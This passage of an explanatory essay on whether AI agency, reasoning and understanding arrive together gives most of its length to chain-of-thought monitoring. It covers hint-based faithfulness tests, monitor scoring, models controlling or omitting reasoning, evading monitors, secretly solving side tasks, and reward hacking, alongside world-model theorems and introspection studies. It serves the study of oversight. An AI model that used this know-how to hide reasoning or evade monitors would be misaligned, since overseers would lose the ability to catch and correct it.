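| Hägele and colleagues: naturally longer attempts | Run-to-run variance of results, as a share of error | Mistakes less consistent |
| Hägele and colleagues: larger budgets | The same | Mistakes slightly more consistent, except for Sonnet 4 |
| Zhou and colleagues: reasoning models and others | Outcome-level | Success more common, but failures harder to pick out on new benchmarks |
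| Rabanser and colleagues: more and less capable agents | Run-to-run variance and outcome-level, among other properties | Small improvements |

None of these studies tested Sutskever's claim directly, because none measured how predictable a model's individual actions are, which is the subject of his chess example. The budget experiment comes closest, but a model that gives the same answer on all 30 attempts may still reach it by steps nobody would have guessed.

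A direct test would give one agent the same tasks with several reasoning budgets and ask people to predict its next action at each step. Researchers could score those predictions the way developers score a language model's next-token predictions. Some of the tasks would have to be ones the agent does better than the people predicting it, because Sutskever argues that prediction should fail on those.

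## Whether written reasoning lets people foresee what a system will do

People who can't work out an agent's next action may still be able to read about it in advance, which is the main reply to Sutskever's claim that reasoning makes systems unpredictable. A grandmaster can't guess a strong chess program's next move, but could predict it easily if the program first stated the move in plain English. Similarly, a coding agent usually writes a chain of thought before it asks to use a tool, so it may write that it plans to delete the failing tests before it deletes them. Other software can hold the request until a monitor, usually a second language model, has read the text.

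A monitor could also watch only what the agent does, which may be enough for drastic actions such as wiping a database. But as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) points out, a model that deliberately does badly on a safety experiment can look just like one that lacks the ability. The chain of thought might show which it is, if it contains the relevant reasoning and people can understand it.

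### The case for reading the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, makes the case for monitoring AI systems' written reasoning. Sutskever was one of four experts who endorsed the paper, so he presumably thinks unpredictable reasoning can still be readable.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a readable plan might appear in the text. The first is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough series of steps that each depend on the last must pass through the text at some point. They think that many of the worst things an AI system could do, such as secretly copying its own weights to another computer, would take enough planning to require written steps. The second is that models learned to write from human writing, so by default people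 can understand what they write.

The other reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to write down their thoughts even on tasks they could do without writing. This habit helps monitors, but further training could change it.

If a harmful plan would need written steps, a harmless-looking chain of thought is some evidence that the model has no such plan. It isn't proof, because the model might write down the innocent part of its reasoning and do the rest internally. If the task needs no written steps, a harmless-looking chain of thought is hardly evidence at all. Korbak and colleagues also concede that some dangerous actions take little thought, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important work. For example, an agent that already has access to a database can delete it with one command.

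Researchers had another reason to trust what models wrote. Reinforcement learning mostly scores the final answer, so a model gains nothing by making its reasoning look acceptable. In several experiments, models that were about to misbehave wrote things like "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" in their reasoning.

### Testing with hints

A chain of thought is faithful if it gives the real reasons for the model's answer. Researchers often test this with a hint. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again, adding a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the remark probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the remark.

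Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used several kinds of hint to test whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Anthropic also trained models on questions where a flaw in the scoring rewarded certain wrong answers. The models learned to pick those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the experiment they mentioned the flaw in under 2% of cases.

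Researchers have to allow for chance in such tests, because a model may change its answer on a second attempt even without a hint. Suppose 20 out of 100 answers switch to the hinted option, but 5 would have switched without the hint. The hint then caused about 15 of the switches. If 5 chains of thought mention the hint, the disclosure rate is 5 out of about 15, or 33%, rather than 5 out of 20, or 25%.

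The Anthropic figures are evidence against treating a chain of thought as a complete account of a model's reasoning, but they are less informative about long, dangerous plans. A model can adopt a professor's answer without writing anything, so the test measures how readily it writes out its reasoning, not what it has to write out to do a hard task. Korbak and colleagues make this criticism of faithfulness tests in general, and add that most such tests use only simple questions.

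### Testing whether a monitor can tell

A monitor needs to know only enough about a model's reasoning to tell, for example, whether the model is cheating. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI directly measured how well monitors can do this, using three types of test.

| Test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change something in the task, for example by adding a hint | Whether the change influenced the answer |
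| Process | Set a problem that has only a few possible solutions | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome-property | Set a task whose result they can check, such as code that might cheat | Whether the result has the property |

They score the monitor by

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases the monitor catches, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest work, so it scores 0. A monitor that decides by coin toss scores 0.25 on average.

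The conference abstract of *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read the chain of thought did better than those that saw only actions, and that longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. In experiments by Hägele and colleagues, a model's mistakes were less consistent when it reasoned for longer. Both results can hold, because a long chain of thought may lead to a different outcome on each attempt and still let a reader foresee the outcome of the current one.

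These tests don't quite measure foresight, however, because the monitor usually reads a finished record and identifies what the model did. Someone watching an agent at step 3 of a long task can read its current plan, but an error message at step 20 may lead the agent to change it. Reading the text mostly gives advance notice of the next action or the next few.

### How training could spoil the text

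Developers could make the chain of thought less reliable by grading it. If graders penalise any mention of cheating, a model can improve its score by ceasing to cheat or by cheating without mentioning it, and developers can't tell which from the score alone. Grading only the final answer reduces the problem but may not remove it. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights produce the answer and the reasoning, so a habit of writing reassuring answers might spread to the chain of thought.

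If developers grade only the final result, the reasoning text may drift away from ordinary language. DeepSeek corrected a mild case of this by rewarding its model for keeping to one language. This reward put direct pressure on the chain of thought but made it easier to read, so such pressure isn't always harmful. Korbak and colleagues also think that grading the reasoning might make models safer in some cases, while somewhat reducing visibility into that reasoning.

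OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users. The main reason, he says, was that the company would sooner or later have felt pressure to clean up the reasoning if the public could read it. A secondary reason was to stop competitors from training their own models on it.

### Reasoning without writing

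Better pre-training could make a model's reasoning less visible even if developers never alter the chain of thought. If one model needed four written steps to solve a problem, its successor may solve it in a single pass through its layers. For a monitor, this reverses Sutskever's contrast between predictable intuition and unpredictable reasoning, because a plan that a model has to write out is easier to foresee than a decision it reaches immediately.

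New architectures could have the same effect. Some researchers have built models that pass their activations, the numbers inside the network, back for further processing instead of turning them into words. A looped transformer, for example, runs the text through the same layers several times before it chooses a token. If a 100-layer network does this four times, it gets 400 sequential steps for each token instead of 100. In principle, the necessity argument still applies to tasks that need more than 400 steps, but there are fewer of them.

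Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covered claims that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-signed the 2025 paper, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

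### Control over the chain of thought

In a November 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak gave another reason for optimism: models had difficulty keeping information out of their reasoning even when told to. OpenAI and several universities tested this with more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing an ordinary question with an instruction about the chain of thought. One task, for example, is to answer a question about genetics without writing "chromosome" in the chain of thought. A model that can't follow such harmless instructions probably can't disguise a harmful plan.

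OpenAI published the results in March 2026 as *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Most models controlled their reasoning successfully less than 10% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, and GPT-5.4 Thinking did so 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. GPT-5.2, which was supposed to avoid the word "XOR", used it, detected the mistake, and then used it four more times. Reinforcement learning had reduced this kind of control more than tenfold, which suggested that the training that improves models' reasoning also keeps it honest.

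About six months later, the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September undercut that reassurance. Its system card reported much greater control, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra could also do much more without writing out its reasoning.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions followed in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
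| Time horizon on mathematics problems with no written reasoning | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

Longer chains of thought are harder to control, so these percentages shouldn't be compared directly with the March figure for GPT-5.4. Comparisons within the table are fair because OpenAI matched the lengths of the chains of thought. In one example, Astra worked through a physics problem entirely in alternating capital and lowercase letters, as instructed. In another, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question, and Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer.

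OpenAI doesn't know why Astra's control increased. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that architectural changes didn't cause the increase. Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning, contrary to the pattern in March. As its control increased, Astra also became able to do more without writing, but this correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

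### What monitors could still see in Astra

OpenAI ran the tests by Guan and colleagues on Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. A monitor that saw everything, the kind OpenAI uses in practice, also generally did worse on Astra. Most of the gap came from shorter chains of thought that left out the evidence, some of which were empty. The gap mostly disappeared when Astra wrote more.

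The problem persisted in a health test that works like the hint experiments. Information that the researchers had added to the questions shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of that information. Oddly, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so a patient who read only the answer would have learned something that the private reasoning left out.

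Another experiment supports the necessity argument. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve a mathematics problem while it worked on a programming task. The problems took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. It solved some, but a monitor with access to everything always noticed. OpenAI concludes that Astra can't hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and that the danger may be largely confined to tasks it can do without a chain of thought. This limits what Astra could conceal, but it is less reassuring than it would have been for Sol, because Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning.

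OpenAI released the model anyway because it judged Astra better aligned, meaning more likely to behave as people intend. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is encouraging, but the number of flags also depends on how well a monitor can spot misbehaviour, so lower monitorability might explain part of the difference.

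### OpenAI's limit

Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, three days after the release. He calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, and says that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". Among his reasons are that models are now better at manipulating their own reasoning and much smarter without writing it down, both of which the Astra tests measured. He adds that agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised.

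Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper, which asked developers to publish monitorability results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) noted that people on both sides of the argument over Astra had written that request. OpenAI did publish its results in unusual detail, and they were unflattering.

The essay promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but Pachocki does not tie this promise to a particular level of monitorability. The system card comes closer, saying that OpenAI will not accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment holds up in new situations. Neither document says where the limit is, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a new model has crossed it. In some tests Astra evaded OpenAI's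 monitors, mostly when researchers had told it to. A later system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading monitors in some tests. OpenAI released that model in November, so it evidently judged that this was still within the limit.

The same blogger had predicted in *Astra is hard to monitor* that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring would very probably no longer be able to do its present job. OpenAI's own research now points in that direction. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low et al., November 2026), which Pachocki co-authored, found that models with a lower pre-training loss reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over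 its reasoning. Wang and colleagues call the ability to reason without a chain of thought and control over reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they get more intelligent.

If the relationship with loss holds, models' reasoning may quickly become less visible, because OpenAI's loss has been falling much faster since February 2026. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) asks every leading company to publish its losses alongside what its models can do without writing out their reasoning, which would at least let outsiders see how fast the change is happening.

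### Whether training could restore it

Pachocki hopes to combine the chain of thought with monitors that read a model's activations directly. Another approach is to train models to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's output:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

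Here H(Y) is a reader's uncertainty about the output Y before reading the chain of thought C, and H(Y | C) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. Suppose an agent is equally likely to repair a program or delete its tests, so the reader starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. An empty chain of thought removes none of it, and one that always reveals the choice removes all of it. If the text always leaves the reader 90% sure of the choice, 0.47 bits remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

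The method needs no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one. The researchers tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to evade a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without such damage, the training made unsafe answers easier to predict from the chain of thought.

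This is good evidence that a loss of visibility need not be permanent. But mutual information doesn't require the text to be understandable to people, and the method puts direct pressure on the chain of thought, which OpenAI has tried to avoid. People can also predict what a model will do from a text that doesn't give its real reason. Such a text is enough for someone who only wants to stop an agent from deleting the tests, but working out what the agent will do in a new situation requires knowing the real reason.

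## Why the three properties might arrive together

In the talk transcribed in *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, Sutskever expected AI systems to become radically different once agency, reasoning, understanding and self-awareness "come together". He didn't explain why one system should have them all. Several arguments could explain this, and they support two different claims. The stronger claim is that a system can't have much of one property without the others. The weaker one is that the methods companies now use tend to improve all of them at once. If only the weaker claim is true, developers could separate the properties by changing their methods.

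### Long tasks need reliable steps

Small errors add up over a long task, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. If any mistake ruins the task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. At 99.9% per step the chance is 90%. The same improvement lengthens the task the agent can complete half the time from about 69 steps to about 693.

An agent that understands more makes fewer mistakes. A coding agent that knows what a configuration file controls, for example, is less likely to change the wrong line. Reasoning helps the agent catch the mistakes it still makes. If it gets 1% of steps wrong but repairs nine out of ten of those in time, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of finishing a 100-step task is about 90%. Developers who improve only a model's understanding or reasoning may therefore also lengthen its time horizon, even if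 they did nothing to make it pursue goals more persistently.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested part of this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models both the plan and the facts for a long but very simple task, so that any errors would come from carrying out the plan. Larger models completed many more steps correctly, even where small models were almost perfect on a single step. Models also made more mistakes when the text contained their own earlier mistakes, unless they reasoned before each step. The calculation above assumes that errors are independent, but these results show that they are not, and reasoning may help more than the calculation suggests.

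But reliability doesn't always require understanding. A payroll program performs millions of steps without a mistake because its surroundings hardly vary. The argument also assumes that somebody has given the system a goal and tools. A chatbot that answers every question correctly still does nothing between messages. Better understanding and reasoning make an existing agent more capable, but they don't turn a system without goals into an agent. Even for existing agents, the effect may be modest, since Rabanser and colleagues found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

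### Training that rewards all three

Reinforcement learning on long tasks might develop the three properties together because it scores only the result. A model repairing an unfamiliar program is more likely to succeed if it finds out how the program works, reasons its way to the cause of the fault, and tries something else when its first repair fails. A single score for a working program therefore rewards understanding, reasoning and agency, so developers don't have to aim at any of them separately.

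*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes another way training for one property could improve another. The paper reports training language models to predict how an agent's digital surroundings would change after each action. It argues that accurate predictions require reasoning and knowledge, which agents also need. To predict what a command will print, for example, a model may have to work through what the command does. But this overlap in skills doesn't force developers to combine such a world model with the agent, and the paper describes both combining them in a single system and keeping them separate.

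Training that rewards a property may also fail to produce it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a high score, which may be a memorised repair or a trick that fools the tests. Experiments by Yue and colleagues and by their critics suggest that it mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. A model could become much more persistent this way without understanding much more. Shared training is a good reason to expect the properties to improve together at companies that train on long tasks, but this depends on the companies' choice of tasks.

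### Choosing what to think about

A system that reasons at length has to decide whether to check its last step, try another approach or stop. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald analysed such decisions in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991) by treating each computation as an action. A computation is worth doing if the expected improvement in the final decision outweighs the time it takes.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 points, each check deducts 1 point for the computation it uses, and a model's current answer has a 60% chance of being right. A check that raises the chance to 80% is worth making, because the higher chance adds 2 points on average. If a second check would raise the chance only to 85%, it would add half a point and deduct 1, so the model should stop. A model that chooses this way would also check more if the deduction for computation were smaller. It therefore adapts to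 the consequences of its choices, as an agent does on Kenton and colleagues' definition.

This is probably the best argument that strong reasoning requires some agency, but it doesn't show that strong reasoning requires much. The model's goal is a good answer, and its only actions are thoughts. A chess program also chooses which lines of play to examine, and nobody expects it to try to acquire more computers. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's terms, such a system might have complex goals but almost no efficacy.

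Reasoning is harder to separate from agency when the next useful step is to get information from outside the model. A model trying to explain a fault in a program may learn more from running the program once than from another thousand tokens of thought. The same weighing of effort against benefit then favours acting, and a reasoner that can't act will do worse on such problems. Its developers would have a reason to give it tools, though they could still refuse.

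### Early theorems about control

The most rigorous arguments concern the link between agency and understanding. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to prove that successful control requires a model. A regulator is anything that keeps outcomes steady despite disturbances, such as an airport's control tower. They measured its success by the entropy of the outcomes:

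H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and lower entropy is better. A heating system that always leaves a room warm has an entropy of zero.

The proof starts with a regulator that, in the same situation, sometimes takes an action that leads to a warm room and sometimes one that leads to a cold room. It could lower the entropy by favoring the action whose outcome is already more common. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each situation. If several actions lead to that outcome, the simplest optimal regulator uses only one of them. Each situation then has exactly one action, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping from situations to actions a model.

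That is a very weak sense of "model". *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the mapping could assign the same action to every situation. A heater that is permanently on would count as a model if the room always needed heat, though nothing in it could predict the effect of opening a window. Low entropy also doesn't mean the room is warm, since a room that is always freezing has an entropy of zero. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some equally successful regulators are not models, but considered them unnecessarily complex.

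*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its surroundings must have learned what causes what. This is closer to what people usually mean by understanding. Suppose a system diagnoses an infection from a patient's fever. The two occur together in ordinary data, but the correlation alone doesn't show which causes the other. If a hospital starts giving everyone a drug that prevents fever, a system that hasn't learned that the infection causes the fever may conclude that infected patients are well.

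Richens and Everitt imagine telling the agent about many such changes, and mixtures of them, and recording where its decision switches. These switching points reveal the causal model. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model has errors roughly proportional to the shortfall. However, the theorem excludes tasks in which the agent's decision changes the surroundings that determine its score, so it covers diagnosis but not a coding agent that edits files.

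### The world-model theorem

Richens and colleagues then proved a theorem about agents that do change their surroundings. At any moment the surroundings are in one of a finite number of states. P is the probability that a certain action in one state leads to a certain next state, and a world model is an estimate of all these probabilities. The theorem assumes that:

- the agent observes the complete state of its surroundings, and the probabilities never change;
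- some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other;
- the agent has at least two actions, and always chooses the same one given the same history and goal;
- for every goal with up to n subgoals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

Anyone who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

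|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a stiff door succeed 70% of the time, and a researcher wants to discover this only from the robot's choices. The researcher has the robot try the door 100 times, with a goal it can meet in either of two ways, by succeeding at most r times or by succeeding more than r times. The robot's first action commits it to one of these. A competent robot bets on more than 50 successes when r is 50, but on at most 90 when r is 90. The researcher tries each value of r and finds that the robot switches at around 70, so the probability must be about 0.7.

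A less competent robot may switch somewhat too early or too late, which is why the bound depends on δ. If P is 0.7, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most

√(0.42 / (100 × 0.9)) = 0.068

With n at 10,001 it is at most 0.007. An agent that can achieve longer goals must therefore have a more accurate world model.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. If P is 0.001, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the permitted error is 0.0047, nearly five times P. The robot could satisfy every assumption without having learned that the door breaks one time in a thousand. So even a very capable agent may not understand the rare accidents that people most want it to avoid.

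Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no such model if it only ever pursues immediate results, because it has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. They tested their method in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered fairly accurate models on average. The error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

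Later work relaxed several assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin on every bet would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing.

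Cifuentes also covered surroundings that the agent can't fully observe, but this extension is weaker than it sounds. The goals refer to the real state of the surroundings, so an agent may achieve one without knowing that it has. In the proof, an agent can do as well as possible by making the right first choice and then moving at random. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent doesn't need to know the hidden state.

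*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) required good performance only on average, a more realistic assumption. Nayebi stresses that an agent need not represent distinctions its goals never test. Even a perfect model of this kind leaves out counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose two treatments each cure half of all patients. The model contains both cure rates, but they don't show whether a patient not cured by the first treatment would have recovered on the second. Mitchell and Krakauer count imagining how things could have gone differently as part of human understanding, so the theorem guarantees less than what they call understanding.

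### What the theorem leaves open about language models

*Qwen-AgentWorld* fairly cites the theorem of Richens and colleagues as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, but the theorem doesn't establish that today's language models have them. To apply it to a coding agent, one would first have to show that the agent's success rate is close to the best possible across a wide range of goals that take many steps. A coding agent's environment also violates the theorem's assumptions, because software updates change what commands do and an agent that deletes a database with no backup can't return to the earlier state. A coding agent may well have a good world model, but the evidence has to come from experiments like those on Othello.

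The theorem also shows only that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators, and that even a rule for choosing actions can be seen as implicitly containing one. The theorem guarantees a world model in this implicit sense. A gigantic table listing the right action for every history and goal, if one could be built, would satisfy the theorem without any reasoning.

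Most importantly for Sutskever's prediction, a system that has learned how its surroundings work need not be an agent. The theorem shows only that an agent must have learned this if it is general enough. Richens and colleagues mention proposals to build passive systems with this knowledge.

### Whether understanding comes from acting

Chai and Railton come closer to arguing for the reverse in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), a University of Michigan working paper that they updated in July 2026. They describe agency as a core element of how AI systems can become more intelligent, and write that "Inquiry is a form of agency, and agency is a form of inquiry." An agent acts because it expects a certain result, and when something else happens it can correct its picture of the world.

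Chai and Railton argue partly from evolution. A sponge larva has only a precursor of a nervous system, but it can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a place to settle on a reef. Even this slight agency helps an organism survive, and an organism that acts can learn from the results. They therefore think that agency and flexible intelligence had to evolve together. Their main example from AI is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. According to its developers, it played better without human input.

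The fever example suggests another reason to think they are right. Action can produce evidence that observation can't. Observing patients may never show whether the infection causes the fever or the fever causes the infection, but giving some of them a drug that prevents fever would help settle the question.

But a system doesn't have to perform the experiment itself. Doctors have already tested such drugs and published the results, and a language model can read them. Evolution produced intelligence without any written records, so its history doesn't show that intelligence can only be produced that way. Chai and Railton themselves note that AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, isn't usually considered an agent because it only makes predictions. AlphaZero also had unusual advantages, since it could play any number of games at no risk and the winner was always clear.

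Their account of agency also allows the properties to develop unevenly. They list seven capacities, including representation, planning, learning and autonomy, and expect different systems to have different profiles. Their argument is strongest for knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how a particular company's software behaves under load. A system that can't experiment will have trouble learning that, however much it reads.

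### Correlated test scores

Statistical evidence comes from *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), which compared 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a single general factor accounted for much of the pattern. Psychologists have found the same in people for more than a century. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025) reported a similar result using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that best accounts for the differences between models. The main component was, in effect, general capability.

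One might conclude that the abilities depend on one another, but model size could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model's reasoning score is its size plus some random variation, and its knowledge score is its size plus separate random variation. If size has a variance of 4 across models and each random part has a variance of 1, the correlation between the two scores is

4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

The correlation would be zero among models of the same size. Similarly, children with bigger feet know more words, because older children have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies.

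Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters scored higher on the general factor, though with diminishing returns. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found in *Observational Scaling Laws* that within a family of similar models, the main component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used in training. Larger models usually also get more data and more training, so a correlation between abilities across all models doesn't show whether the abilities depend on one another or only rise together with size, data and training.

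Analyses that go beyond the general factor also find some separation between abilities. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, labelled reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Epoch's second component was high for models good at agentic tasks but relatively weak at mathematics and vision. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, which is why the title mentions "Claudiness". So models with similar general capability can differ in how well they act as agents, apparently because of how their developers trained them.

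A common cause is still a reason to expect the three properties to arrive together. As long as companies keep enlarging and training the same general-purpose models, most abilities will probably keep improving at the same time, even if none of them requires the others.

### Uneven abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) found a much less even pattern when it compared models with people. It defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models out of 100, with up to 10 points for each of ten broad abilities taken from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got all 10 points for mathematics and 7 for reasoning about new problems, but none for storing new long-term memories.

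This doesn't contradict the correlations. If every model scored 50 points higher in mathematics than in memory, the two scores could still be perfectly correlated, because a model that beat another in mathematics would beat it by the same amount in memory. A correlation shows that abilities tend to rise together, not that they will reach human level at the same time, which is closer to what Sutskever predicted.

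GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and later models would presumably score higher, but their abilities are still uneven. Models can now solve research problems in mathematics, yet all six that Hong tested in 2026 fell short of what Epoch expects of an employee. The zero for memory also matters for Sutskever's picture of superintelligence, since a very able 15-year-old who couldn't store new memories would never learn a profession. Agency isn't one of the ten abilities, so the profile is mainly evidence that reasoning can develop well ahead of some kinds of learning.

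### Self-awareness

Sutskever briefly explains that he adds self-awareness because it is useful, since we are part of our own world models. This makes sense for an agent, which would handle some situations badly if its world model left it out. If a coding agent knows that its software will soon delete its oldest messages, it can write notes in time. If it knows that another copy of itself is editing the same files, it can avoid overwriting that copy's work.

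The world-model theorem gives this argument little support, because it recovers only the probabilities of what follows from an action, not how the agent chooses its actions or what it will remember. Chai and Railton appeal instead to the principle that a good regulator needs to model both the process it controls and its own power to affect that process. They cite Conant and Ashby, whose theorem doesn't prove anything about self-models. A better reason to expect self-models is that training on long tasks will reward an agent for knowing its own limits.

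Self-awareness in this sense doesn't require conscious experience. Chai and Railton distinguish access consciousness, which is representing one's own mental states and using them to guide action, from having experiences such as pain. They see no good reason to think that current agents have experiences, but they think self-models may be a beginning of access consciousness.

Experiments have found some self-knowledge in language models. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a particular behaviour, such as choosing the riskier of two gambles, without ever describing that behaviour. When asked about themselves, the models trained on risky choices described themselves as inclined to take risks. Models trained to write insecure code also rated their own code as less secure. This self-knowledge is useful, but it doesn't show that the models examined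 their own internal states, because the training may have changed their self-descriptions along with their behaviour.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested for something closer to introspection in *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025). He identified the pattern of activity inside a model that corresponded to a concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and almost never reported an injected thought when he had added nothing. In the successful cases, it reported that something was unusual before it had written the concept's name, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own text.

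In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the matching pattern to its earlier activations, the model more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. The model seems to have checked its earlier internal state to decide what it had intended, though altering that state easily misled it.

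A success rate of 20% under favourable conditions is far from the self-awareness that Sutskever predicted, though newer models may do better. Self-knowledge can also be as uneven as other abilities. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, could add two numbers but described its method incorrectly. An agent may be able to predict when it will run out of memory but not to explain why it chose its last action.

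## Whether understanding can be built without agency

The world-model theorem leaves open whether a system can understand a great deal without being an agent. Some researchers want to build AI that understands enough to help with medicine or physics but pursues no goals, and so would have no reason to deceive people or resist shutdown. Even if this is possible, companies might prefer to build agents.

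### Systems that have one property without another

AlphaZero pursues a win at chess or Go very effectively and reasons by searching ahead, but it represents only the game, not the people playing it. If its opponent fainted, it would calculate its next move as usual. It also can't protect its power supply, even if that would help it win.

Weather models have the opposite combination. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, from 2023, uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict its state six hours ahead. It then repeats the process with its own prediction as the current state, producing a ten-day forecast in 40 steps. GraphCast has a kind of world model, and its repeated steps count as reasoning in the loosest sense, but it has no preference for one kind of weather over another.

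Pre-training, like the training of a weather model, rewards only prediction, but it teaches a language model about far more than weather. The resulting model predicts text written by people, who have goals. If a user gives it the start of a swindler's letter, it will probably continue the swindle, and the letter could harm whoever receives it even if the model has no goal of its own.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks that existing AI has "agency without intelligence", a phrase from the title of his 2023 paper on ChatGPT. He uses "agency" in a modest sense, roughly that a system interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state and adapts. He argues that AI can solve problems without needing to be intelligent. A dishwasher, for example, cleans plates without understanding dirt because engineers enclosed a simple machine in a box that suits it.

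This describes warehouse robots well but GPT-6 Astra less well, since Astra worked out the rules of games that nobody had adapted for it. Floridi could reply that this still isn't real intelligence, but then the disagreement is mostly about what "intelligence" means.

### Tools and services

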